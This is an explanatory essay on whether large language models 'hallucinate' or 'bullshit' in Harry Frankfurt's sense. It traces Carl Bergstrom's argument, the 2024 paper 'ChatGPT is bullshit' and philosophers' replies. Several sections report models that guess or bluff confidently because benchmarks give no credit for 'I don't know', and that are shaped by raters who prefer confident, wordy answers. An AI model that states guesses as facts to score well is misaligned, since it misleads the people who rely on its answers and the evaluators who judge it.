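# Carl Bergstrom's argument that large language models bullshit rather than hallucinate

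## Frankfurt's idea of bullshit and its first uses for chatbots

Engineers and journalists usually say that a chatbot has hallucinated when it presents a falsehood as fact. The biologist Carl Bergstrom argues that they should call this bullshitting, because the chatbot's large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word) produces sentences without regard for whether they are true.

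Bergstrom is an evolutionary biologist at the University of Washington and a member of its Center for an Informed Public. According to his Scientific American author profile, he has spent a decade writing scholarly articles on the spread of misinformation. He and his colleague Jevin West created a university course called "Calling Bullshit" and then wrote a book of the same name. He set out his case about chatbots at length in April 2023, in an Undark magazine essay written with the computational biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu. He uses "bullshit" in a narrower sense than the everyday insult, a sense that comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

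### The liar and the bullshitter

Suppose a stranger asks a passer-by the way to the station. A liar knows that the station is to the left and sends the stranger right. A bullshitter doesn't know where the station is but doesn't want to look ignorant, and so confidently says "second left, past the church". Those directions may well be correct, but the bullshitter would have given them wherever the station was, whereas the liar had to keep the real route in mind to send the stranger the wrong way.

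In *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that sold very well as a small book in 2005, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a liar must think he knows the truth, while a bullshitter need not, and that whether a statement is false doesn't affect the bullshitter's decision to make it. Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. He also thinks bullshit does more damage than lying, because a liar still pays attention to the facts in order to get around them, while a habitual bullshitter may lose the habit of paying attention to them at all. He expects a lot of bullshit wherever circumstances push people to talk about things they don't know, and chatbots are regularly put in that situation.

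What makes someone a bullshitter, though? Frankfurt's text contains two answers, and they don't quite fit together.

He reaches one of them through a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge, was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out, and told him that she felt like a dog that has been run over. Wittgenstein replied with disgust that she had no idea how such a dog feels. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurdly intolerant, but he thinks it identifies something real. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel bad, and she had not made a slip. She just wasn't trying to get the description right, though she need not have been hiding anything. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

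Later in the essay, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter's one indispensable mark is that he "misrepresents what he is up to". The bullshitter wants his audience to think he is trying to tell them how things are, when he isn't. Frankfurt seems to need this condition because of bull sessions, in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex without anyone holding them to what they say. The friends aren't concerned with whether what they say is true, but Frankfurt doesn't count their talk as bullshit because nobody pretends otherwise. Bull sessions therefore suggest that bullshit takes more than a lack of concern for truth, though Pascal's remark about the dog suggests that it doesn't require deceit.

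The passages can be partly reconciled. Wittgenstein, as Frankfurt reads him, took Pascal's remark for a serious attempt at description. Perhaps the pretence lies in the form of her remark and not in any plan of hers, since a flat statement invites the hearer to assume that the speaker is trying to get it right. Frankfurt doesn't put it that way. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, leans towards deceit, as the title indicates. An anniversary essay in Prospect finds a related tension in the comparison with counterfeiting, because a convincing fake takes the skill and deliberation that bullshit is supposed to lack. Frankfurt had warned on his first page that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions would be somewhat arbitrary.

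People who talk without regard for the truth usually hide that fact too, so in their case it matters little whether bullshit requires deception about the speaker's aims. The question matters much more for a computer program, which can lack concern for truth in the thin sense that a thermostat does, but can't deceive anyone about its aims unless it has some. The philosophers who took up the question in 2024 divided the concept on this point into "soft" bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "hard" bullshit, which does.

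On their course website, Calling Bullshit, Bergstrom and West define bullshit in their own way, as language, statistics or graphs "intended to persuade" people by impressing and overwhelming them, and showing "a blatant disregard for truth and logical coherence". Their wording has varied slightly. Salon (2017) printed "impress, overwhelm, or persuade", while the definition in their book, reproduced in the course reader *Calling Bullshit Chapter 03*, has "persuade or impress" and adds distraction and intimidation to the methods.

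Bergstrom and West depart from Frankfurt by making the wish to win the audience over part of the definition. Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter may not care what his audience ends up believing about the subject. His example is a Fourth of July orator who talks grandly about the Founding Fathers and wants only to pass for a patriot. Bergstrom and West also include disregard for logical coherence, so an argument built on correct figures can still be bullshit if nobody cared whether the conclusion followed. This suits a course about the misuse of data. Their website leaves open whether false claims that come from innocent mistakes count too. For Frankfurt they could not, since a person who makes an honest mistake was trying to get it right. The phrase "intended to" raises the same difficulty for machines as Frankfurt's talk of deceit, because both require someone with intentions.

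### How a chatbot of 2022 produced an answer

Whether "disregard for truth" describes a language model depends on how the model generates text. This process had three parts in the chatbots that prompted the argument.

The bulk of the training was prediction. Galactica, a model for scientists that the company Meta released in November 2022, learned by "repeatedly playing a fill-the-blank word-guessing game", in the words of The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. In more detail, the program reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that might come next. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the word that really does come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, so as to make that word a little more probable. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm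 of the probability that the model gave it. For a text of words w₁, w₂, …, w_T, training tries to make this sum small:

L = −Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

For example, a model might predict that "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" with probability 0.80 and "Sydney" with probability 0.15 (invented numbers). If the training text continues with "Canberra", the penalty is about 0.22. If the writer had the facts wrong and the text continues with "Sydney", the penalty is about 1.90, and the adjustment makes the model more likely to predict "Sydney". The formula has no term for which city is the capital. Truth affects the training only indirectly, because people who write about Australia mostly get its capital right.

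To produce an answer, the program computes the probabilities for the next word, draws one word at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers can adjust the draw to favour likelier words. With the numbers above, an unadjusted draw would give "Sydney" about fifteen times in a hundred. Every later word then has to follow on from "Sydney", so the program tends to add plausible support for a wrong start. ChatGPT did not look anything up when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and it produced correct and incorrect sentences by the same procedure.

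ChatGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the chatbot is rewarded for answers that this model scores highly. Galactica's public demo had no such training. Willison (2023) quotes a member of its team who described it as a "base model", released partly to collect scientific questions for later training of that sort. Critics were therefore using one word for both a pure text predictor and a program also trained to please human judges. Raters will mark down an answer if they spot an error, but may reward the one that sounds best if they can't check it.

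### What "hallucination" meant

Computer vision researchers did not at first use "hallucination" to mean a fault. Eric Mjolsness used the word in his 1986 doctoral thesis, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a well-known method of "face hallucination", which adds plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. In the 2000s, machine translation researchers began to use the word for a failure, and by 2017 a team at Google was applying it to translations unrelated to the source sentence, which anyone could inspect and compare with the output.

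Programs that write freely often have no such input, and people began comparing their output with facts about the world instead. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist, wrote in 2015 that his small text-generating network had hallucinated a link in a citation. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it described as "confident statements that are not true". After ChatGPT came out, newspapers including The New York Times began using the word in this sense, and the Cambridge Dictionary added it in 2023. This broad sense covers an invented reference, a wrong date and a popular myth repeated from the training text, whatever the cause of each.

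### Who first called it bullshit

Bergstrom was not the first to apply the word "bullshit" to language models. In August 2020, a few months after OpenAI had described GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that the program "has no idea what it's talking about". A bloviator is a windbag, which is close to a bullshitter. Within weeks, Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) explicitly connected GPT-3 to Frankfurt. The essay opens with the first sentence of *On Bullshit* and asks what becomes of the idea that bullshit is a mark of human speech.

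The word spread with Galactica, a model that Meta had trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific documents and offered as a tool for working with the scientific literature. Users found that it made up papers, sometimes under the names of real researchers, and that it would write a history of bears in space as readily as an article on protein complexes. Meta took the demo down within three days. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of language models, immediately responded in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, where he asked whether AI had come to "mixing reality with bullshit so finely we can no longer recognize the difference".

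Bergstrom first applied the word to a language model in the same few days, three months before the post that people usually quote. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that collected scientists' reactions, quotes him complaining that Galactica "pretends to be a portal to knowledge" when it is "just a random bullshit generator". He also told the technology site CNET that the demo was like the game in which a player types half a sentence and lets autocomplete finish the story. The CNET article, which survives in World Culture Pictorial's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers*, adds that Galactica has no motive and does not actively try to produce bullshit. Bergstrom's complaint about pretending is Frankfurt's point about misrepresenting what one is up to. But if Galactica has no motive, it cannot misrepresent itself in that sense, and the pretence lies with the people who presented a text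 predictor as a source of facts.

ChatGPT followed two weeks later. On 6 December 2022 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a post now on their site Normal Tech, cited Frankfurt and called ChatGPT "the greatest bullshitter ever" by his definition. They pointed out that developers train such models to produce plausible text, and that OpenAI itself acknowledged that the training contained no source of truth. They also said, though later uses of the word often omit this, that models seemed to pick up some ability to tell true from false as a by-product of learning to produce convincing text. When researchers had a model judge its own proposed answers, it did far better than chance. If that is right, the lack of a source of truth in training does not settle whether a trained model can tell true from false.

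Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School used the word the same month in a Harvard Business Review article, which NYSSCPA's *New Chatbot Could Mean Sweeping Changes for the World of Work* (2022) summarised on 15 December. Mollick was mostly enthusiastic about ChatGPT, but he called it "a consummate bullshitter" and said that he meant this technically. His example was that ChatGPT, if asked to explain how we know that dinosaurs had a civilisation, would respond with convincing invented facts. He defined bullshit as convincing nonsense "devoid of truth", which differs from Frankfurt's sense, in which bullshit may be true. By the end of January others were using the label too, as Narayanan remarked in an interview with Angwin (2023), *Decoding the Hype About AI*.

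Bergstrom's post of 13 February 2023 therefore came late in the sequence. He told Meta, OpenAI and Google, "Your AI chatbot is not hallucinating. It's bullshitting." He said the companies had designed it to do this and, using the words of his own course, described the design as producing authoritative-seeming text with a blatant disregard for truth and logical coherence. Three days later, The Irish Times' *Why chatbots are bound to spout bulls**t* (2023) compared ChatGPT to the Macedonian teenagers who once made up news stories to get clicks and advertising money, and did not much care whether anyone was deceived.

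The post does differ from what Marcus had written in November in two ways. Marcus had said in one short piece that Galactica prevaricates, confabulates and mixes in bullshit, as if the words were interchangeable. Bergstrom made the choice of word his whole point and said "hallucinating" was the wrong one. He also answered, in passing, the awkward question of whose intent is involved. In his post, the companies have the aim of sounding authoritative, and they built the chatbot to achieve it.

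## Bergstrom and Ogbunu's 2023 essay

On 6 April 2023, seven weeks after Bergstrom's post, he and Ogbunu gave their reasons for it in an opinion piece, Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*. Besides "hallucination", the essay considers "confabulation", another term from psychiatry. Its argument has five steps:

1. A hallucination is a false sense impression, which can lead to false beliefs. Someone who hears voices, for instance, may come to believe that a government agency is sending messages. A language model has no sense impressions, and no beliefs "in the conventional sense", so it doesn't hallucinate.
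2. Confabulation is a better fit. A person who confabulates unknowingly produces a false memory to fill a gap, and a model fills gaps in its training text. But in medicine both words refer to the effects of an apparent malfunction in the senses or the mind.
3. A model's falsehoods don't come from a malfunction. Its designers built it to make up plausible responses, and to guess when the training text gives no guidance.
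4. The model doesn't know whether its output is true, and the rules of logic don't constrain it. The output therefore fits both Frankfurt's account of bullshit and the one in Bergstrom and West's book.
5. Bullshitting takes intent, which a model may not have, but the intent can belong to the designers. Algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade people "without taking care to maximize the truth or logical consistency" of what comes out.

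### Four words for one false answer

The essay's example is ChatGPT claiming that 2.5 billion people live on Mars. Bergstrom and Ogbunu don't report what the user had asked. Suppose it was a plain question about the planet's population. Whichever word one picks for the answer then suggests a cause and a remedy:

| Word | Implied cause | Implied remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The program has the right figure and gives another on purpose | Remove the motive for deceiving; the facts are already there |
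| Hallucination | Something like a faulty sense reports people who don't exist | Repair the faulty part |
| Confabulation | The program lacks the fact and fills the gap unawares | Supply the missing fact, or a way to look it up |
| Bullshit | The program's way of answering never depended on the truth | Change what its makers reward, or don't ask it for facts |

If the essay is right that models have no beliefs, ChatGPT can't have lied about Mars. Confabulation fits the example less well than step 2 implies. Plenty of writing makes it clear that nobody lives on Mars, so the training text probably had no gap here. A birthday is a better example of confabulation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

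The Mars answer looks more like a separate fault that Bergstrom and Ogbunu list, which occurs when a question differs a lot from those in the training text. Their example is whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead. People seldom write down the population of an empty planet, but they often write down that of a country, which is usually a large number.

The remedies in the table can be used together, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 supports the remedy for confabulation. Jakub Pachocki, who worked on the model, told Fortune (2023) that its larger size and additional training text seemed to be part of why it was more accurate.

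Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy that belongs in the last row, although they still call the errors hallucinations. They want tests of language models to state a confidence level t, and to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A program that has probability p of being right then scores p − 9(1 − p) points on average if it answers, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.9. Under the usual scoring, which has no penalty, a guess never scores less than "I don't know".

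### Not knowing and not caring

Step 1 is right about the ordinary meaning of "hallucination". The philosophers Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry (2024) strengthen the point in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, arguing that hallucinations occur in perception, whereas a chatbot's answer is language production, which cognitive scientists class as a kind of action. But engineers can reply that technical terms often drift from their original meanings. Kalai and colleagues note that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience" but keep the word.

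The step therefore shows only that the word may mislead the public. Bergstrom and Ogbunu worry about this because they think the word encourages the old misconception that AI works much like a human brain. But "bullshitting" is also a word for something people do. Pantsar and Fabry reject it partly for that reason, and prefer to say that an answer is wrong or inaccurate. Bergstrom and Ogbunu can avoid the objection if the bullshitter is a person, as step 5 suggests.

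Step 4 also has a gap. Bergstrom and Ogbunu describe Frankfurt's bullshitter as someone who "doesn't know or care" about the truth, but then argue only that models don't know it. For Frankfurt, not caring about the truth is what makes someone a bullshitter. A student who guesses in an exam and writes "this is a guess" in the margin isn't bullshitting, even though they don't know the answer.

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of training, and their account helps to keep ignorance and indifference apart. In the first stage the model learns to predict text. They prove that it will then make errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof connects producing statements with sorting them. Take an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then, roughly,

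rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

The exact version subtracts two terms. The first is small when there are far more possible wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and the second is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors come from ignorance, in the sense of an inability to tell true from false.

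The second stage includes training on human preferences and is supposed to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that remain on how models are scored. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues compare these models to students who bluff in written exams. A bluffing student is quite close to Frankfurt's bullshitter, so this half of their explanation supports the essay.

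### What "by design" covers

Step 3 conflates the claim that nothing has broken with the claim that the designers built the program to do this. An aspirin tablet that makes the stomach bleed isn't defective, but nobody designed it to cause bleeding.

Pantsar and Fabry, who criticize the word "bullshit", accept that chatbots are not malfunctioning when they make factual mistakes. They attribute the mistakes to the way a chatbot finds patterns, not to bugs, and describe it as a system built to work most of the time. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, likewise lists the idea that hallucinations are "a mysterious glitch" among common misconceptions.

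Later research complicates even this claim. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes a model in which Anthropic researchers found a circuit that produces "I don't know" by default. A signal for familiar names switches the circuit off. Sometimes the signal fires for a familiar name when the model lacks the answer, and the model then makes something up, which does look like a malfunction. This doesn't refute what the essay says about the ChatGPT of early 2023, but it means that step 3 needs to be checked for each model.

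The claim that designers intended the result depends on whether "design" means the procedure or the purpose. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it said the program could "challenge incorrect premises". In its example, a user asks about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. An older, related model replies that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT points out that he died in 1506 and then answers as if the visit had happened. A chatbot with that purpose has failed if it states a population for Mars, even though its procedure for choosing words ran normally.

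OpenAI accepted that ChatGPT would sometimes guess, though it was not aiming for falsehoods. In the same announcement, the company said that it was hard to stop ChatGPT from writing plausible but incorrect answers, partly because training it to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. OpenAI therefore knew about the problem when it released the program, and accepted some wrong answers in return for more right ones.

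### Did the makers take care?

Bergstrom and Ogbunu claim that the model doesn't know what is true and that its makers didn't take care to maximise truth. The claim about the makers can be true of one product and false of another, and whether it is true can change over time even if the model still doesn't know what is true.

It was already doubtful for OpenAI when the essay appeared. Three weeks earlier, according to Fortune, the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had said of GPT-4, "We just teach it not to hallucinate". On 5 April, the day before the essay came out, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) called factual accuracy "a significant focus". It said that the company had improved GPT-4 using answers that users had flagged as incorrect, and that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content. These are a company's statements about its own product,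 but they describe it taking some care over accuracy.

How strict the standard is depends on what "maximize" means. If makers must put truth above everything, including the number of questions answered, probably no general-purpose chatbot has ever met it. Nor can caring about truth require preventing every error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the true answers on all possible inputs. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. These claims are compatible, because a model that declines fails to give the true answer but doesn't state a false one.

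Researchers can also measure how often a model declines to answer. OpenAI published results for two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The two models got about the same share right, but the older one guessed far more often. It gave a false answer to about 99% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with a third for the newer model.

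Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) uses nearly the same ratio on different questions, and reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model. This is evidence that "by design, it guesses" no longer describes every model. It isn't evidence of knowledge, because a program that declined every question would score 0%. Models still make mistakes on easy questions like the one about Mars. Rojas's *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026) reports that the best score was 92.4% in a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

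Step 5 also requires that the makers designed the program to impress or persuade. Human raters may have helped make the program impressive or persuasive without anyone planning it. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that ChatGPT was too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often have a similar preference for confident answers over hedged ones. A company that only asked raters which answer was better can therefore end up with a program that impresses people, though this is harder to excuse once the company knows about the effect.

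### Who is the bullshitter?

If the designers supply the intent, the natural conclusion is that the company is the bullshitter and the model is its instrument, just as a firm that sells printed horoscopes may be bullshitting but the paper they are printed on is not. Bergstrom and Ogbunu never quite say this. Their title accuses ChatGPT, and their sentence about designers still describes "algorithms" as bullshitting. The comparison is imperfect, because somebody wrote the horoscope, whereas OpenAI chose only the general manner of answering and nobody there had the population of Mars in mind.

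Suppose two identical chatbots both say that 2.5 billion people live on Mars. One comes from a firm that never bothered about accuracy, and the other from a firm that worked hard on it and failed. Step 5 blames the makers, so it oddly implies that only the first chatbot is bullshitting. Frankfurt could accept this, because he thinks that whether something is bullshit, like whether it is counterfeit, depends on how someone made it. But then step 4, which is entirely about the model, can't settle whether the model's answer is bullshit.

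Pantsar and Fabry object that appealing to designers' intentions changes the subject from the chatbot's mistakes to the people who built it, and that nobody has evidence of a plan to deceive users. They are criticizing the philosophers who took up the argument in 2024, but they note that Bergstrom and Ogbunu make a similar point in their Undark essay. The objection about evidence mostly doesn't apply to the essay, because its argument requires carelessness about truth, not a plan to deceive. The objection about changing the subject is fair, although readers who want to know whom to hold responsible may welcome the change.

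Bergstrom could also appeal to his and West's course website, where they say that one can "call bullshit" on a falsehood whatever its author intended. One could then call bullshit on the Mars answer without any theory of intent. But one could also call bullshit on an honest mistake, so the word would no longer indicate what caused the error.

### Why the authors care about the word

Bergstrom and Ogbunu believe that the words people use for AI affect how they use it and how they see its errors. They point to a gap between what the technology does and what the average user thinks it does. Smartphones, video games and many other technologies have the same gap, but Bergstrom and Ogbunu think the stakes are higher with AI. In their medical example, ChatGPT invents facts about the best drug regimen for a patient who is waiting in the next room. They mention education as another practice built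 on contact between experts and the people they serve, but give no example of what might go wrong there.

The medical case shows that "bullshit", unlike "wrong", can describe a correct answer. If the program recommends the right drug, a doctor who calls only its mistakes hallucinations may assume it was working properly this time. On Frankfurt's account, the correct answer could also be bullshit and would need the same checking. Oddly, Bergstrom and Ogbunu hardly use this advantage of the term, and apply it mainly to "false facts, confidently asserted".

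The essay offers no evidence on whether a change of vocabulary would make users more careful. An experiment could test this by showing people the same chatbot errors under different names and measuring how far they trust the next answer. OpenAI already warns users without the new word, telling them in its help pages that "confidence isn’t reliability". When the Indian site The Wire Science reprinted the essay, its headline, *The Truth About ChatGPT’s ‘Hallucination’*, kept the term Bergstrom and Ogbunu wanted to replace.

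Bergstrom and Ogbunu say they don't mean to stir up fear of a "war against the machines", and they don't argue that AI threatens human survival. They close with a warning about everyday use. If people wait too long, they write, the flaws in these programs "may become too big to fix", and people won't have the right words to describe the problems that follow.

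## The 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit" and the philosophers' replies

In June 2024, fourteen months after the Undark essay, the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a similar case at greater length in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, published in the journal Ethics and Information Technology. They don't cite the essay, so the two are best read as parallel arguments. Bergstrom and Ogbunu thought bullshitting takes intent and looked for it in the people who design chatbots, but the Glasgow philosophers argue that one kind of bullshit takes no intent to mislead.

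### Soft and hard bullshit

Frankfurt described the bullshitter as indifferent to the truth and deceitful about what he is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater require only the indifference, defining bullshit in general as "any utterance produced where a speaker has indifference towards the truth of the utterance". They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, and soft bullshit if he doesn't. A student who hasn't done the reading and tries to sound as if he had is producing hard bullshit. Fania Pascal's remark to Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog is soft bullshit, because it's implausible that she meant to deceive him about her knowledge of such dogs.

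"ChatGPT is bullshit" gives two reasons for counting soft bullshit as bullshit. First, Frankfurt feared that bullshit weakens respect for the difference between true and false, and someone who talks for the sake of talking can weaken it without hiding anything. Second, Frankfurt treated advertising as a classic source of bullshit, including Marlboro advertisements suggesting that smokers are as brave as cowboys. Everyone expects advertisers to exaggerate, so the advertisers were hardly pretending to believe it.

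The wider definition also seems to include bull sessions, which Frankfurt wanted to exclude. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention his exclusion in a footnote, but they don't explain how soft bullshit would exclude them.

### The argument that ChatGPT qualifies either way

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether its output is true. If it does have intentions, Hicks, Humphries and Slater think these would reflect its design, and that its makers designed it to continue a text in a likely, human-sounding way. True sentences are often likelier than false ones, since people are right more often than chance. But producing some truths is compatible with bullshitting, because human bullshitters also mix in some truth to be more convincing.

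Strictly, this shows only that ChatGPT meets the general definition of bullshit. A program that intended to pass itself off as a person would be a hard bullshitter, and by the paper's definitions nothing can be both hard and soft. This problem is easy to fix, because "ChatGPT is bullshit" keeps the general notion for cases where one can't tell which kind it is.

A more serious difficulty is that the Glasgow philosophers' account of ChatGPT's training covers only next-word prediction, not reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pantsar and Fabry list factual accuracy among the aims of that later training. If ChatGPT gets its intentions from what its developers trained it to do, giving correct answers should be one of them. The Glasgow philosophers could reply that this training instils only an aim of looking accurate, but that is less plausible for questions whose answers the raters could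 check.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, even though a rock, like ChatGPT, can't care about the truth. They distinguish the two on the grounds that ChatGPT produces meaningful sentences and seems to make claims without anyone dictating them. A book contains sentences but doesn't produce them. They also say that ChatGPT's design makes it good at bullshit, unlike that of a pen or a dictionary.

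A pocket calculator is a harder case. When someone enters 7 × 8, it displays 56, which looks like a claim, though the calculator, like the rock, has no concern for truth. If it isn't bullshitting, that must be because its makers designed it to give right answers. But then a lack of intentions isn't enough to make ChatGPT a bullshitter, and whether it is one depends on what its makers designed it to do. The Undark essay relies on the same claim about design.

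### The case for hard bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, because that would require it to have something like an intention to mislead. They suggest two ways it could have one.

One argument that ChatGPT has intentions is based on its function. Developers refined ChatGPT through a process rather like selective breeding, and some philosophers of mind explain animals' aims by the functions that selection gave them. If ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech, and if such a function counts as an intention, then ChatGPT intends to seem like an ordinary conversational partner with beliefs and aims. It would then be misleading people about its agenda, by seeming to have one when it often has none.

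The other route is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For instance, one can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win. According to the paper, assuming that ChatGPT wants to convey the truth leads to bad predictions. Assuming that it is hallucinating leads people to try to correct its inputs, which had not worked well by 2024. Assuming that it is bullshitting gives better warning of when it will go wrong.

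But testing the paper's claim by its predictions can also count against it. A program that wanted people to take it for a person should deny being a program, but ChatGPT normally says it is an AI when asked. In OpenAI's example about Columbus arriving in 2015, a desire to be accurate predicts ChatGPT's correction better than a desire to sound human does.

Pantsar and Fabry object that the argument confuses ascribing intentions to ChatGPT with ChatGPT having them. Hard bullshit, by definition, requires an actual intention to mislead, and the usefulness of describing ChatGPT as if it had one doesn't show that it does. A follower of Dennett would reject the distinction, because on his view a system has beliefs and wants, in the only sense that matters, if we can reliably predict its behavior by ascribing them to it. That reply works only for people who accept his theory, and Hicks, Humphries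 and Slater concede that their case for hard bullshit relies on controversial views about the mind. By contrast, *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study that measures models' indifference to truth, treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

The Glasgow philosophers' fallback is that ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine" and the person using it is the bullshitter. They have in mind a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is true, but who wants the marker to believe that an attentive person wrote it. This account fits cheating well, but not the doctor in the Undark essay who asks about a drug regimen, since the doctor wants the truth and isn't trying to impress anyone.

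### Where the paper and the essay differ

The paper and the Undark essay reject "hallucination" for much the same reasons, but they object to "confabulation" for different ones. Bergstrom and Ogbunu objected mainly that it suggests an illness. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that it implies the program fills a gap only when an answer is false, whereas it predicts the next word in the same way when the answer is true. Pantsar and Fabry add that confabulation, in the sense that concerns memory, involves seeming to remember one's own past, and a chatbot has no personal past.

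The point about process leads Hicks, Humphries and Slater to say explicitly that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right, an idea the essay left mostly unused. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to prepare a brief found that most of the cases it cited didn't exist. By the paper's reasoning, the real cases deserved no more trust than the invented ones until somebody had looked them up.

In *On Chat AI and BS*, a KMWorld columnist disagrees with the paper and keeps the word "hallucination", but applies it to everything a language model produces. On this view, the model is like someone who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert that happens to contain some. Used this way, "hallucination" covers true answers as well as false ones, as "bullshit" does, but it also suggests that the model believes what it outputs, which the Glasgow philosophers wanted to avoid.

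### Whether a program can say anything at all

Sarah Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University, had already submitted her own article on the subject when the Glasgow paper appeared, and added a discussion of it during review. Fisher (2024) thinks Hicks, Humphries and Slater are broadly right to connect language models with bullshitting, but that Frankfurt's account doesn't apply as easily as they suppose.

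She suggests that indifference may be a state of mind, in which case a thing without a mind can't be indifferent. She grants for the sake of argument that it can, but objects that being indifferent to the truth of what one says requires saying something, and philosophers usually hold that saying something requires intentions. Wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees isn't telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" aren't greeting anyone.

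Fisher therefore defines mindless bullshitting without mentioning speakers or attitudes, as producing a statement in response to a request for facts "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". The definition excludes requests for fiction, which is an improvement on Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who say that one can describe ChatGPT as bullshitting whenever it produces output. That would seem to include a requested limerick.

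They could accept most of this and keep their main claim. Their paper already relies on the view that a chatbot's sentences have meaning whether or not the chatbot means anything by them. If they changed "speaker" in their definition to "whatever produced the sentence", Fisher's objection would be much weaker.

Pantsar and Fabry would resist the amendment too. They treat "bullshitting" as a metaphor that likens something chatbots do to something people do, and argue that a metaphor fails when the two are too different. In their view, it fails for soft bullshit because the paper describes ChatGPT as "engaged in the business" of producing utterances and mentions an agenda in its definition, but a chatbot doesn't engage in anything or have an agenda.

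Their point about the agenda seems mistaken. Soft bullshit is bullshit produced without an intention to mislead anyone about an agenda, so something with no agenda easily meets that condition. The phrase about business is loose, but "produces" could replace it. The claim also may not be a metaphor. Hicks, Humphries and Slater define bullshit and argue that ChatGPT fits the definition, so a critic has to show that the definition is bad or that ChatGPT doesn't fit it. The calculator example challenges the definition, while a theory of metaphor does not.

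### Whether looking things up ends the bullshitting

Fisher defines bullshitting as answering without having assessed the answer, so by her definition a program that assesses its answers is no longer bullshitting. The Glasgow paper rejects this consequence. Fisher thinks developers could build in the assessment at different stages. A program might draft an answer and compare it with online sources before the user sees it, or it might detect a request for facts and pass it to a search tool or a calculator. One of her examples is a plug-in that let ChatGPT send questions to Wolfram|Alpha, a system that computes answers from stored data. She writes that ChatGPT is no longer bullshitting whenever it uses the plug-in successfully.

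Hicks, Humphries and Slater discuss the same tool and conclude the opposite. ChatGPT writes its query to Wolfram|Alpha as it writes everything else, by estimating what such a query is likely to look like, and in 2023 tests it often failed to phrase problems in a form the tool could use. When it does get an answer back, they argue, it uses the answer to make its text more convincing, not to pass on the information.

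The failures in 2023 show that the tool was unreliable then, which Fisher doesn't dispute. The argument about how ChatGPT writes its queries is meant to hold however reliable the tool becomes, and it looks too strong. Frankfurt's bullshitter gives the same directions wherever the station is, but if a program's answer changes whenever the fact in the database changes, the fact controls the answer, however the query was produced.

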